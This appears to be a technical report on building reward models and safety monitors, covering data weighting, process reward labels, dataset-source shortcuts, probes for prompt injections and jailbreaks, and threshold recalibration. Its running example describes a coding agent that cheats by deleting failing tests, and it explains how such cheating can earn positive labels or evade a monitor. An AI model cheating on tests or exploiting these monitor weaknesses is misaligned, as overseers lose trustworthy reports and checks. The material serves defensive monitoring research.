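When some of the borrowed pairs help and others hurt, a builder can weight them instead of accepting or rejecting a whole source. In an October 2026 study, Driss and colleagues learned these weights from a small, trusted set of target pairs. They start by giving every training pair a weight of 1 and training a reward model. They then compute how the model's loss on the target set would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more, and adjust the weights:

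$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Pairs that raise the target loss get less weight, and pairs that lower it get more. The researchers repeat the process over several training runs. In the 70–30 example, cutting the weight of the second group's labels on the disputed pairs to 0.1 would raise the margin from 0.85 to log(0.7/0.03), or about 3.15. The same group's labels on readability could keep their full weight.

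The main test used about 155,000 Arena preferences to train a model for science, mathematics and coding questions. Without weights, the loss on held-out questions was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every pair even odds. Weighting reduced it to 0.557. That comparison favours weighting, because 6,796 target pairs guided the weights, while the unweighted model used none of them. In a fairer test, both methods had the same target pairs. At every budget the researchers tried, setting aside 250 of those pairs to learn the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them.

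The study also found that training on 45,000 human preferences gave a lower loss than training on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. Combining the two did no better than the human labels alone, but with learned weights the combination did best. Mixing in preferences that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users could also raise the loss, especially when human data were scarce, and weighting nearly always fixed this.

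Most of these results are losses, which can fall because a model becomes less overconfident, even if it ranks no more pairs correctly. But Driss and colleagues also ranked chatbots by their average reward scores and compared the result with a ranking from human votes. Over nine splits of the chatbots, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights that minimised the target loss, and 0.95 with weights chosen to improve the ranking. A builder should therefore learn the weights from a measure close to how the model will be used.

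Learning the weights takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated training, but weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text, which let them weight new data without repeating the process. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) assigns weights for a narrower purpose, to stop a reward model from relying on surface cues. It estimates how giving each training pair more weight would affect performance on the different parts of RM-Bench, then solves for the weights that should produce the desired change.

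### Step labels with two meanings

A reward model can also grade each step of a solution, which helps locate a mistake. Researchers call this a process reward model and have mostly studied it in mathematics. Human annotators can mark each step correct or incorrect, but this is slow.

A cheaper method gives a language model the problem and the solution up to a certain step, has it finish the solution several times, and checks the final answers. With eight continuations, the estimated chance of success from step $t$ is

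$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{8}$$

A soft label is $\hat{c}_t$, and a hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both depend on what the model does after the step, whereas a human label depends only on the step.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this matters. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds that 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime. A human annotator would mark that step wrong, because 481 = 13 × 37. But if two of eight continuations correct the mistake and reach the right answer, 3 + 37 = 40, the step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. A reward model that Xie and colleagues trained on labels from continuations gave the false step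 a score of 88.9 out of 100.

The opposite error happens when a step is correct but the model fails to finish the problem in every continuation. If each of eight continuations has a 10% chance of success, there is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that all of them fail and the correct step gets a hard label of 0. An incorrect step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has the same chance of getting that label.

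### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on step labels from three sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling continuations and once with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The human labels came from PRM800K, a public dataset with different solutions.

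Each reward model was tested in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, it chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score was the share of chosen solutions with the right answer. On the ProcessBench benchmark, it had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. Its score there was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, averaged over four sets of problems.

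| Step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors and the worst at selecting answers. But the three models differed little in selecting answers, and all of them did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2.

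Best-of-8 selection is a poor test of a step grader because it gives full credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. The Qwen team tested graders separately on such solutions. A model trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them, while one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of labels from continuations, located it in 3.8%. A coding agent that passes its tests by cheating presents a similar problem, so the team building its reward model shouldn't choose one by how often the attempts it selects pass.

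The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the continuation labels and the judge's labels placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A model trained on them located errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 selection changed little. The filter reduced the amount of training, but every solution still needed both kinds of label.

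For their final 7-billion-parameter model, the team applied the same filter to a larger set of 3 million examples and kept about half. That model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8 selection, beating the model trained on human labels on both. It also beat the 72-billion-parameter judge, which scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly. Requiring agreement may have removed some of the judge's mistakes.

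The two meanings also require different ways of combining step scores. If each of three steps has an independent 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But if each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and the score after the third step is 0.8, the chance for the whole solution is 80%. In the Qwen experiments, the last score worked best for models trained on continuations, while the product or minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. If a model were trained on a mixture of the two kinds of labels without marking which was which, no way of combining its scores would be clearly right. These experiments show that the labels differ, but none of them trained such a model, so they don't measure how much harm mixing the labels would do.

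### Separating or correcting the two kinds of label

One fix is to give each kind of label its own output. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained a shared model with one output for whether a step is correct and another for the chance of success. The correctness labels came from a language model, and the success labels came from continuations. To select a solution, the method adds the correctness output to a weighted chance of success.

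When a jointly trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among 512 solutions, accuracy on a set of competition problems was 63.4%, compared with 58.4% for a model trained only on correctness. On Chinese university entrance problems, it was 50.4% compared with 47.3%. Some of the gain probably comes from using two scores to choose a solution, since combining the scores of existing reward models also helped, without joint training. A builder could therefore get part of the benefit by training two separate models.

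Other fixes try to make labels from continuations better estimates of correctness. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the success rate after a step by the sampling model's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1. Suppose a strong model normally solves a problem 80% of the time and a weak one 40%. If a step leaves those rates unchanged, its rescaled label is 1 for both models, so labels from both can go into the same training set. *SCAN* rescales labels for steps shortly before the first detected error, where labels are least reliable, and uses hard labels elsewhere.

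To label a step, Xie and colleagues have a language model check whether each continuation that reached the right answer did so by correcting that step. If it did, they count the continuation as a failure. They then train a reward model on the labels and, where a label differs from the model's prediction by more than a set amount, replace it with the prediction. For example, if the allowed difference is 0.3 and the model predicts 0.36, a label of 1 becomes 0.36. They repeat this twice more with smaller allowed differences. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the retraining. But a confident mistake by the reward model can become a training label.

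Both methods average slightly more than the 56.5 of the Qwen team's model trained on human labels, but the results by difficulty are less favourable. The table gives ProcessBench scores for models with about 7 billion parameters, from the easiest problems to the hardest.

| Step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, uncorrected | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
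| Continuations, rescaled | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 |
| Continuations, checked and revised | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Continuations and judge agree | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

The rescaled and revised labels beat human labels on the two easier sets but not on the harder ones. Their remaining weakness is false alarms. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on rescaled labels recognised only 48% of the fully correct solutions and the one trained on revised labels 61%, compared with 87% for the model trained on human labels. One would expect this if the sampling models often failed to finish hard problems after a correct step. Only the agreement filter beat human labels on all four sets, but it used a much larger judge and more training data.

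For the team's coding agent, labels from continuations could reward the steps the monitor should flag. Once the agent has deleted a failing test, its continuations are more likely to pass the remaining tests, so the deletion looks like progress. Hidden tests would catch some of these cases, but an agent that deletes the test and later fixes the bug would still get a positive label for the deletion. The team wants to flag every attempt to cheat, so it needs labels for what the agent did at each step. It could still sample continuations to train a separate output that predicts whether the agent will complete the task, as long as it doesn't add that output to the cheating score.

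## Stopping the model from using the data source as a clue

The monitor can learn to score an example partly by where it came from when the sources differ in their share of bad cases and something in the text reveals the source. This can happen even after the team has matched the sources' formats and reconciled their labels.

### How a data source becomes a clue

Suppose the team trains a model on 1,000 coding transcripts, 80% of which contain cheating, and 1,000 chat examples, 20% of which are unsafe. File names and test output identify the coding transcripts, so the model could flag all of them and pass every chat example without checking for cheating or unsafe content.

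| Source | Bad cases | Harmless cases | Verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding transcripts | 800 | 200 | Flag all | 200 false alarms |
| Chat examples | 200 | 800 | Flag none | 200 misses |

This rule is right on 80% of the 2,000 items, but wrong on every honest coding transcript and every unsafe chat example. Testing on the pooled data would hide the problem, because the pooled AUROC is 0.80 even though the AUROC within each source is only 0.5. The pooled figure is higher because most pairs of one bad and one harmless case contain a coding transcript and a chat example.

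A monitor trained only on the coding transcripts would also learn that cheating is common, but it wouldn't link cheating to file names or test output, because these appear in honest and cheating runs alike. Once chat examples are added, those features distinguish the coding data, where cheating is common, so the monitor can learn to treat them as evidence of cheating. Suppose the monitor adds up evidence as log-odds, and strong signs of a coding transcript contribute log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An honest run full of file names, with slight evidence against cheating (−0.3), then scores 1.09. A cheating run that is mostly conversation, with no clear sign of either source and good evidence of cheating (1.0), scores only 1.0. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the honest run ranks above the cheating one. It would work for a change in the overall share of bad cases, which shifts all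 scores equally.

A model can rely on the data source as a clue even when the content is enough to give the right answer. *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* (Banatt, Rajendran and Packer, 2023) showed this with handwritten digits coloured red or green. A small network trained on red digits from 5 to 9 recognised 97.2% of green digits from 5 to 9. When green digits from 0 to 4 were added to the training set, it recognised none of the green digits from 5 to 9. Every green digit in training was 4 or lower, so the network ruled out the higher digits by colour, although it still used shape to tell digits of the same colour apart. With photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, though sometimes by only a few points.

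The team would recreate this experiment if it took honest transcripts from its own agent but took every cheating transcript from a public dataset. The monitor could then learn that the team's agent never cheats. In the picture experiments, the harm began to shrink once the training data included about 5–20 examples of the missing classes from the target source for every 100 borrowed ones. If that ratio carries over from small image models, a team with 1,000 borrowed cheating transcripts would need 50 to 200 from its own agent before the harm began to shrink.

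### A second hospital's X-rays

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the cleanest controlled demonstration. It trained image classifiers on four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital. For nine labels and every choice of a base hospital and an added one, it compared a model trained on the base hospital alone with a model trained on both, which made 108 settings with three seeds each. It tested both models on both hospitals, so the added images came from a place where the model would be used.

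They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images, split by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease. The source rule in the coding and chat example would score 0% on this measure. Compton and colleagues note that an earlier study had found higher average accuracy after pooling data from two hospitals, which can happen even when accuracy falls for one group.

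Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the base hospital's, the share rose to 51%. These counts alone don't prove that pooling is harmful, since chance would lower the score about half the time if the second hospital made no difference. But training on images from the hospital used in the test should have helped, and it helped only about half the time.

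The changes in performance within each patient group are stronger evidence of a shortcut. If a model uses the hospital as a clue, it should do better on sick patients at the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients at the other hospital, and worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found both changes in 37 of the 47 settings where performance worsened (79%).

The images reveal which hospital they came from. A network could identify the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time from a central patch of 8 × 8 pixels. The internal activations of models trained only to detect disease separated the hospitals almost perfectly but predicted disease with 70–80% accuracy.

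Harm was generally greater when the added hospital had less disease than the base hospital. A simpler explanation also fits this pattern: more healthy images make the model predict disease less often everywhere. That could lower worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't readily explain why accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut favours and fell for the rest. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but seldom with detecting pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see, so the hospital may be a more useful clue to it.

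Sources can differ in ways other than their share of positive cases. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, argue that each added source brings a gain from more data and a loss from moving the training set away from the target. In their simplest example, the distance between the training mixture and the target is a weighted average:

$$d_{\text{mix}} = \frac{n_1}{n}\,d_1 + \left(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\right)d_2$$

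Here $n_1$ of the $n$ examples come from a close source at distance $d_1$, and the rest from a source at distance $d_2$. With 2,000 examples at distance 0.1 and 6,000 at distance 0.5, the mixture is at distance 0.4. Real measures of distance aren't exact weighted averages like this, but Shen and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, adding a source must increase the distance.

They suggest using a small sample to estimate each candidate source's distance from the target, then adding the closest sources first. They apply this to data from intensive care units. A builder should use this only to decide which sources to test first, because similarity to the target was an unreliable guide in Siboni and Rostami's tests.

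### Testing on a dataset left out of training

Ordinary testing can't expose a source shortcut, because the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the shortcut no longer helps, because the builder trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. The builder repeats this until every dataset has been left out once.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to probes that detect malicious prompts. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets and included jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI system will read. Fomin merged a very small dataset into a much larger one of the same kind, leaving 17. Six of these were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could label every prompt in those 11 just by recognising the dataset.

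With ordinary cross-validation, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. In the leave-one-dataset-out test it reached 0.912. On the other three models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six datasets had their own official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Main content | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
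| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Nobody could have predicted these drops from the ordinary test scores. The drops also depended on the model. A probe on the Llama model caught 98.9% of one set of injections hidden in tool results, while a probe on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model caught none of them.

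To look for the cause, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from these features 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Fomin then measured how much of each feature's weight survived the removal of a dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

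Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, $r_j$ is 0.03. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if $r_j$ was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, and the figure was 44% on a Gemma model. The count depends on the cutoff, since 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. The count may also include legitimate features. A feature for password requests would lose its weight if the only dataset with such requests were missing, and Mosscap accounted for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset.

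Deleting the 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. In a further experiment, Fomin found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset, removed them and retrained the probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on injections in emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on injections in tool results. Some of these directions evidently also help to identify attacks.

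Choosing which directions to keep may work better than choosing which to remove. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) takes a few directions from the activations of a model playing harmful and harmless characters. It reports that probes for deception and sycophancy generalised better across datasets when they used these directions instead of raw activations.

Accuracy can drop in the leave-one-dataset-out test for reasons other than shortcuts. The best threshold in Fomin's test ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only examples of one kind of attack.

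*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tests a classifier on attack types missing from its training data. The dataset places malicious and harmless instructions in the same positions and uses words such as "ignore" in both, and a rule based on position alone is right only 54.4% of the time. The classifier still scored 100% on a random split, but 75.5% when the test included three attack types absent from training. Adding 24 examples of two of these types to the training data raised its score on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. However, every encoded prompt in the dataset is an attack, so the classifier may have learned to treat all encoded text as an attack.

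### A clue left by the way errors were made

A single dataset can contain the same kind of shortcut if its bad cases come from a different process than its harmless ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found one in a benchmark that asks a judge which step of an agent's run caused a failure. The benchmark's creators inserted an error by adding an instruction at one step and letting the agent continue. In the 311 runs of a text-game agent, the steps after the error contained no written reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

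Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on these runs, using two seeds for each. All four judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on runs of tasks they hadn't trained on, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without fine-tuning. The researchers then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error where it was. The smaller judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the larger ones lost 36 and 31. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so the added text itself did not make the task much harder.

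The fine-tuned judges switched to the new last step with reasoning in at most 8.4% of the runs where they had originally been right. Their wrong answers were spread over the steps after the error. A builder who checks only whether the verdict follows the clue would have missed the problem, so the test should also measure the loss of accuracy.

The team's cheating transcripts could contain a similar trace. If the prompts for the cheating transcripts permit shortcuts and those for the honest transcripts don't, the monitor can use that permission to predict the label. The team should use the same prompts for both kinds of run, or remove the prompts from the monitor's input. It should also reserve some unprompted cheating for the test set. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that a simple classifier reading the words of one turn at a time located 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of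 natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Most of the natural errors came from different kinds of task than the inserted ones, which may explain part of the contrast.

### Balancing the labels within each source

The most direct remedy is to give every source the same share of bad cases. In the example, the team could discard harmless chat examples until 80% of the remaining chats are unsafe, which leaves 200 unsafe and 50 harmless. The source would then no longer predict the label, but the team would lose 750 of its 2,000 examples. It could instead keep every example and make each group count as 500 by giving a weight of 0.625 to examples in the two groups of 800 and 2.5 to those in the two groups of 200. Examples in the smaller groups, including any that are mislabelled, would then have more influence on training.

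Compton and colleagues tested balancing by discarding healthy images. In the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing beat the unbalanced mixture in 45, but it beat training on the base hospital alone in only 33. In the 61 settings where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it threw data away. Across all settings, training on the balanced mixture did worse than training on the base hospital alone 27% of the time, compared with 43% for the unbalanced mixture. With the amount of data held fixed, the figures were 16% for the balanced mixture and 51% for the unbalanced one.

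Balancing removes the overall link between source and label, but not necessarily the link among similar inputs. If cheating runs are longer than honest ones, and one source has longer transcripts overall, then a transcript of a given length is more likely to be cheating if it comes from the source with shorter transcripts. The model can therefore still improve its predictions by identifying the source.

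Balancing also can't help with a source that has only one kind of label. Fomin tried weighting examples by dataset size in two ways, weighting them by attack type, and balancing the classes within each dataset. None of these improved accuracy on datasets left out of training. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so no set of weights could have separated dataset from label. A team in that position needs to find or write examples with the missing label.

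### Matched pairs and a common format

Writing both cases of a pair together removes many clues at once. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets this way because the words alone revealed the label in many public ones. For one dataset, they had Claude rewrite each harmful request and write a harmless version that shared as many words as possible. For example, a request for a printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes became a request for one that makes passable stage money. When certain words kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, later pairs used those words in the other kind.

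They then placed both requests of a pair in the same jailbreak template, email or tool output. Each template therefore contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so recognising the template doesn't help identify the harmful ones. Wu and Wei show how to build such data, but they used it to study how probes improve with scale and didn't measure how much the matching helps.

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system provides some evidence that stopping a model from using such clues helps. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that an early version gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from datasets of tweets. It also reacted to the names of groups. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or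 an object such as a blanket, so that neither the insult nor a word like "black" was enough to predict the label. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure suits rare categories and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Some of the gain may come from having more data.

Counterfactual pairs for a judge serve the same purpose, as long as the rewriting leaves no trace the judge could use as a clue. A builder can also use edited copies to find suspicious training examples. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit responses during reward model training without changing their meaning, and give less weight to preference pairs whose scores shift or ranking flips. They report that the resulting models are more robust.

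For data the team can't rewrite, it can remove the easiest clues by converting every source to the same layout, stripping dataset-specific headings and system prompts, and cutting examples to similar lengths. The X-ray result suggests that subtler traces will remain, so the team should then train a small classifier to predict the source and measure how much is left. High accuracy shows only that the monitor could use the clue. To test whether it does, the team should also put some of its own transcripts into another source's layout and check whether the monitor's scores change.

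### Group-robust and source-adversarial training

Some training methods try to stop the model from using the clue without changing the data. Group-robust training, or GroupDRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. If the groups in the coding and chat example are the four combinations of source and label, the source rule has an error of 20% on average but 100% in its worst group, so this objective strongly penalises it.

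Banatt and colleagues compared several methods on the 12 combinations of picture styles. With ordinary training, adding target-style pictures of the other classes lowered performance by an average of 32 points. The drop was 12 points with GroupDRO, 23 with an adversarial method and 37 with invariant risk minimisation, which trains the model to use features that predict the label equally well in every source. GroupDRO helped most, but performance still fell 36 points in the worst combination, and the method requires the builder to know which source each example came from. Fomin's seven remedies did not include GroupDRO.

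Source-adversarial training adds a second network, the critic, which uses the main model's internal features to distinguish the data sources. Training adjusts the critic to widen the difference between its average scores on the two sources, and adjusts the main model's features to narrow that difference while still predicting the labels. Markov and colleagues used this method to adapt a moderation model from public text to the text OpenAI received from users. The critic needed no labels, so they could use 100,000 unlabelled examples of user text. The table gives scores on user text without and with the method, averaged over three seeds.

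| Labelled training data | Self-harm | Hate | Average of eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.38 → 0.53 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.46 → 0.53 |
| Public, synthetic and user text | 0.621 → 0.632 | 0.843 → 0.818 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

Adversarial training helped greatly when the team had no labelled user text. Once the team had 60,000 labelled examples, the method added little on average and slightly lowered the scores for hate and violence. The labels themselves raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.71.

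Adversarial training can do harm when the share of bad cases differs between sources. Suppose 80% of the coding data and 20% of the chat data are bad cases. If the features looked the same in both sources, the monitor would have to flag the same share $q$ of each. It would then get at least $|0.8 - q|$ of the coding cases and $|q - 0.2|$ of the chat cases wrong. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 30%, compared with 20% for flagging every coding case and no chat case. Teams should therefore balance the labels before using adversarial training. In Fomin's test, where many datasets contained only one class, adversarial training gained 0.4 points overall, and no setting was both better and stable across seeds.

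### Giving each source its own question

A large difference between sources doesn't always cause harm. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to detect dangerous actions in agent transcripts and added conversations in which users sought help with cyberattacks to the training data. The monitor was still improving when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1. Training on the conversations alone produced 75% of the improvement from training on agent transcripts.

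Each dataset in this experiment had its own question in the prompt. That may have helped, because the question identifies the source, so the model can connect the share of bad cases with the question and gains less from using file names or style as clues. This explanation is a guess, because Martin and Roger didn't compare separate questions with a single shared one. The team could easily test it by asking "Is the user seeking harmful help?" about chat examples and "Did the agent cheat?" about transcripts.

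A model may ignore the question even when each task has its own. After training on cyberattack conversations, a model kept answering yes to harmful requests when Martin and Roger asked it whether the user was French, though it had answered correctly before the training. It had learned to recognise the task from the data rather than from the question. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this and reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly.

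## Setting the decision threshold again after the data mixture changes

Auxiliary data usually changes the share of bad cases in training, which shifts a monitor's scores even when it still ranks cases in the same order. A team that keeps its old threshold may then blame the new data for errors that a different threshold would remove.

### How the share of bad cases moves a score

A score is calibrated if it matches how often cases with that score are bad. Of the transcripts that score 0.8, for example, 80% should contain cheating. For a calibrated score $s$, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds into two parts:

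$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{p(x \mid \text{bad})}{p(x \mid \text{harmless})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first part compares how common a transcript like $x$ is among bad cases and among harmless ones. The second depends only on $\pi$, the share of bad cases in the training data. If that share changes to $\pi'$ and the cases within each class stay the same, every score shifts by the same amount in log-odds:

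$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \left[\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right]$$

Suppose the team has 1,000 cheating transcripts and 1,000 honest ones, and adds 1,000 more honest ones. The odds of cheating in the training set fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which halves the odds implied by every score. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.33, and 0.90 becomes 0.82. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the monitor stops flagging transcripts that used to score between 0.50 and 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 restores the old verdicts.

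The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a change in this direction. Doubling the safe examples from an equal split made the guard more permissive, and some borderline test items went from "unsafe" to "safe". The passage gives no figures, and it conflicts with a later one in which the stricter of two labelling models is the one trained with extra safe examples. The formula supports the first account, so the later passage may have the two models' names swapped.

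The correction fails if the added examples differ from those already in their class. Suppose the team adds 1,000 harmless chat messages instead of honest transcripts. The share of bad cases again falls from a half to a third, but a model that can tell chats from transcripts should still score transcripts as before, because half of them still contain cheating. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would then needlessly raise the false alarm rate. Auxiliary data, such as labels that excuse failed attempts, can also change only some scores, and no single shift can undo that. The formula is therefore a first guess for the team to check on real transcripts.

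### Telling a moved threshold from lost ability

The check is to compare the old and new monitors on the same transcripts at the same false alarm rate. Say the old monitor misses 20% of cheating and has a false alarm rate of 10%. After retraining, the miss rate at the old threshold is 50% and the false alarm rate is 2.5%. Two very different monitors could produce those figures:

| Monitor | Misses, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | Misses at 10% false alarms | AUROC |
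|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.92 |
| New, version A | 50% | 2.5% | 20% | 0.92 |
| New, version B | 50% | 2.5% | 35% | 0.86 |

Version A only needs a lower threshold. Version B has got worse, because it still misses 35% of cheating after the team lowers the threshold to restore the old false alarm rate.

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including ones at which nobody would run a monitor, so it can hold steady while misses rise at the false alarm rate the team can accept. In that case, the team should judge the monitor by its miss rate at that false alarm rate.

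A guard model that separates attacks from harmless prompts well can still perform badly if its threshold is wrong. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model on 1,050 prompts, half of them prompt injections. Its AUROC was 0.968. With a threshold of 0.15, it allowed every harmless prompt, but 47.8% of the prompts it allowed were attacks. Resetting the threshold using other labelled prompts reduced that share to 13.5%, and the guard still allowed 93.1% of the harmless prompts.

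When a model has become less able to tell positives from negatives, misses and false alarms can both rise, which moving the threshold alone can't cause. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained image classifiers to detect the eye disease glaucoma on one of three public datasets, then tested them on the other two. The average AUROC fell from 0.913 on images from the training source to 0.702 on the other datasets. Misses rose from 17% to 27% and false alarms from 13% to 49%. Choosing a new threshold on 10% of the target images cut false alarms to 33% but raised misses to 39%, so the average of the two rates improved only from 38% to 36%.

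Training on two of the datasets together didn't help either. The AUROC on the third was 0.695, compared with an average of 0.702 for classifiers trained on one source. Some of the original thresholds were close to arbitrary. On the easiest dataset, 13 of 15 classifiers separated the validation images perfectly, and many thresholds therefore worked equally well. Across all 45 classifiers, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.95.

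A detector can need a new threshold and also have lost some of its ability to tell the classes apart. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a test of a compliance probe across 20 domains. The AUROC was nearly as high between domains as within them, and never below 0.79. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median false alarm rate of 7% in the others, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile. The false alarm rate at 95% detection also rose, from 27.7% within a domain to an average of 34.7% across domains. That rate is normally measured with a separate threshold for each test set, so the rise suggests that the probe also became worse at telling the classes apart.

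Many published results give only a miss rate and a false alarm rate. If both rise after extra training, by more than chance would explain, the monitor got worse. If one rises and the other falls, the reader can check whether ignoring some of the old monitor's flags at random would beat the new monitor. In the example, ignoring three quarters of the old monitor's flags at random would cut false alarms from 10% to 2.5% and detection from 80% to 20%. A new monitor that caught less than 20% at that false alarm rate would be worse. One that caught 50% could be version A or version B, and the specification gaming results from Yang and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way.

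### How badly calibrated guard models are

A guard's score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups verdicts by the model's confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a guard is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 80 of them are right, that group's gap is 15 percentage points.

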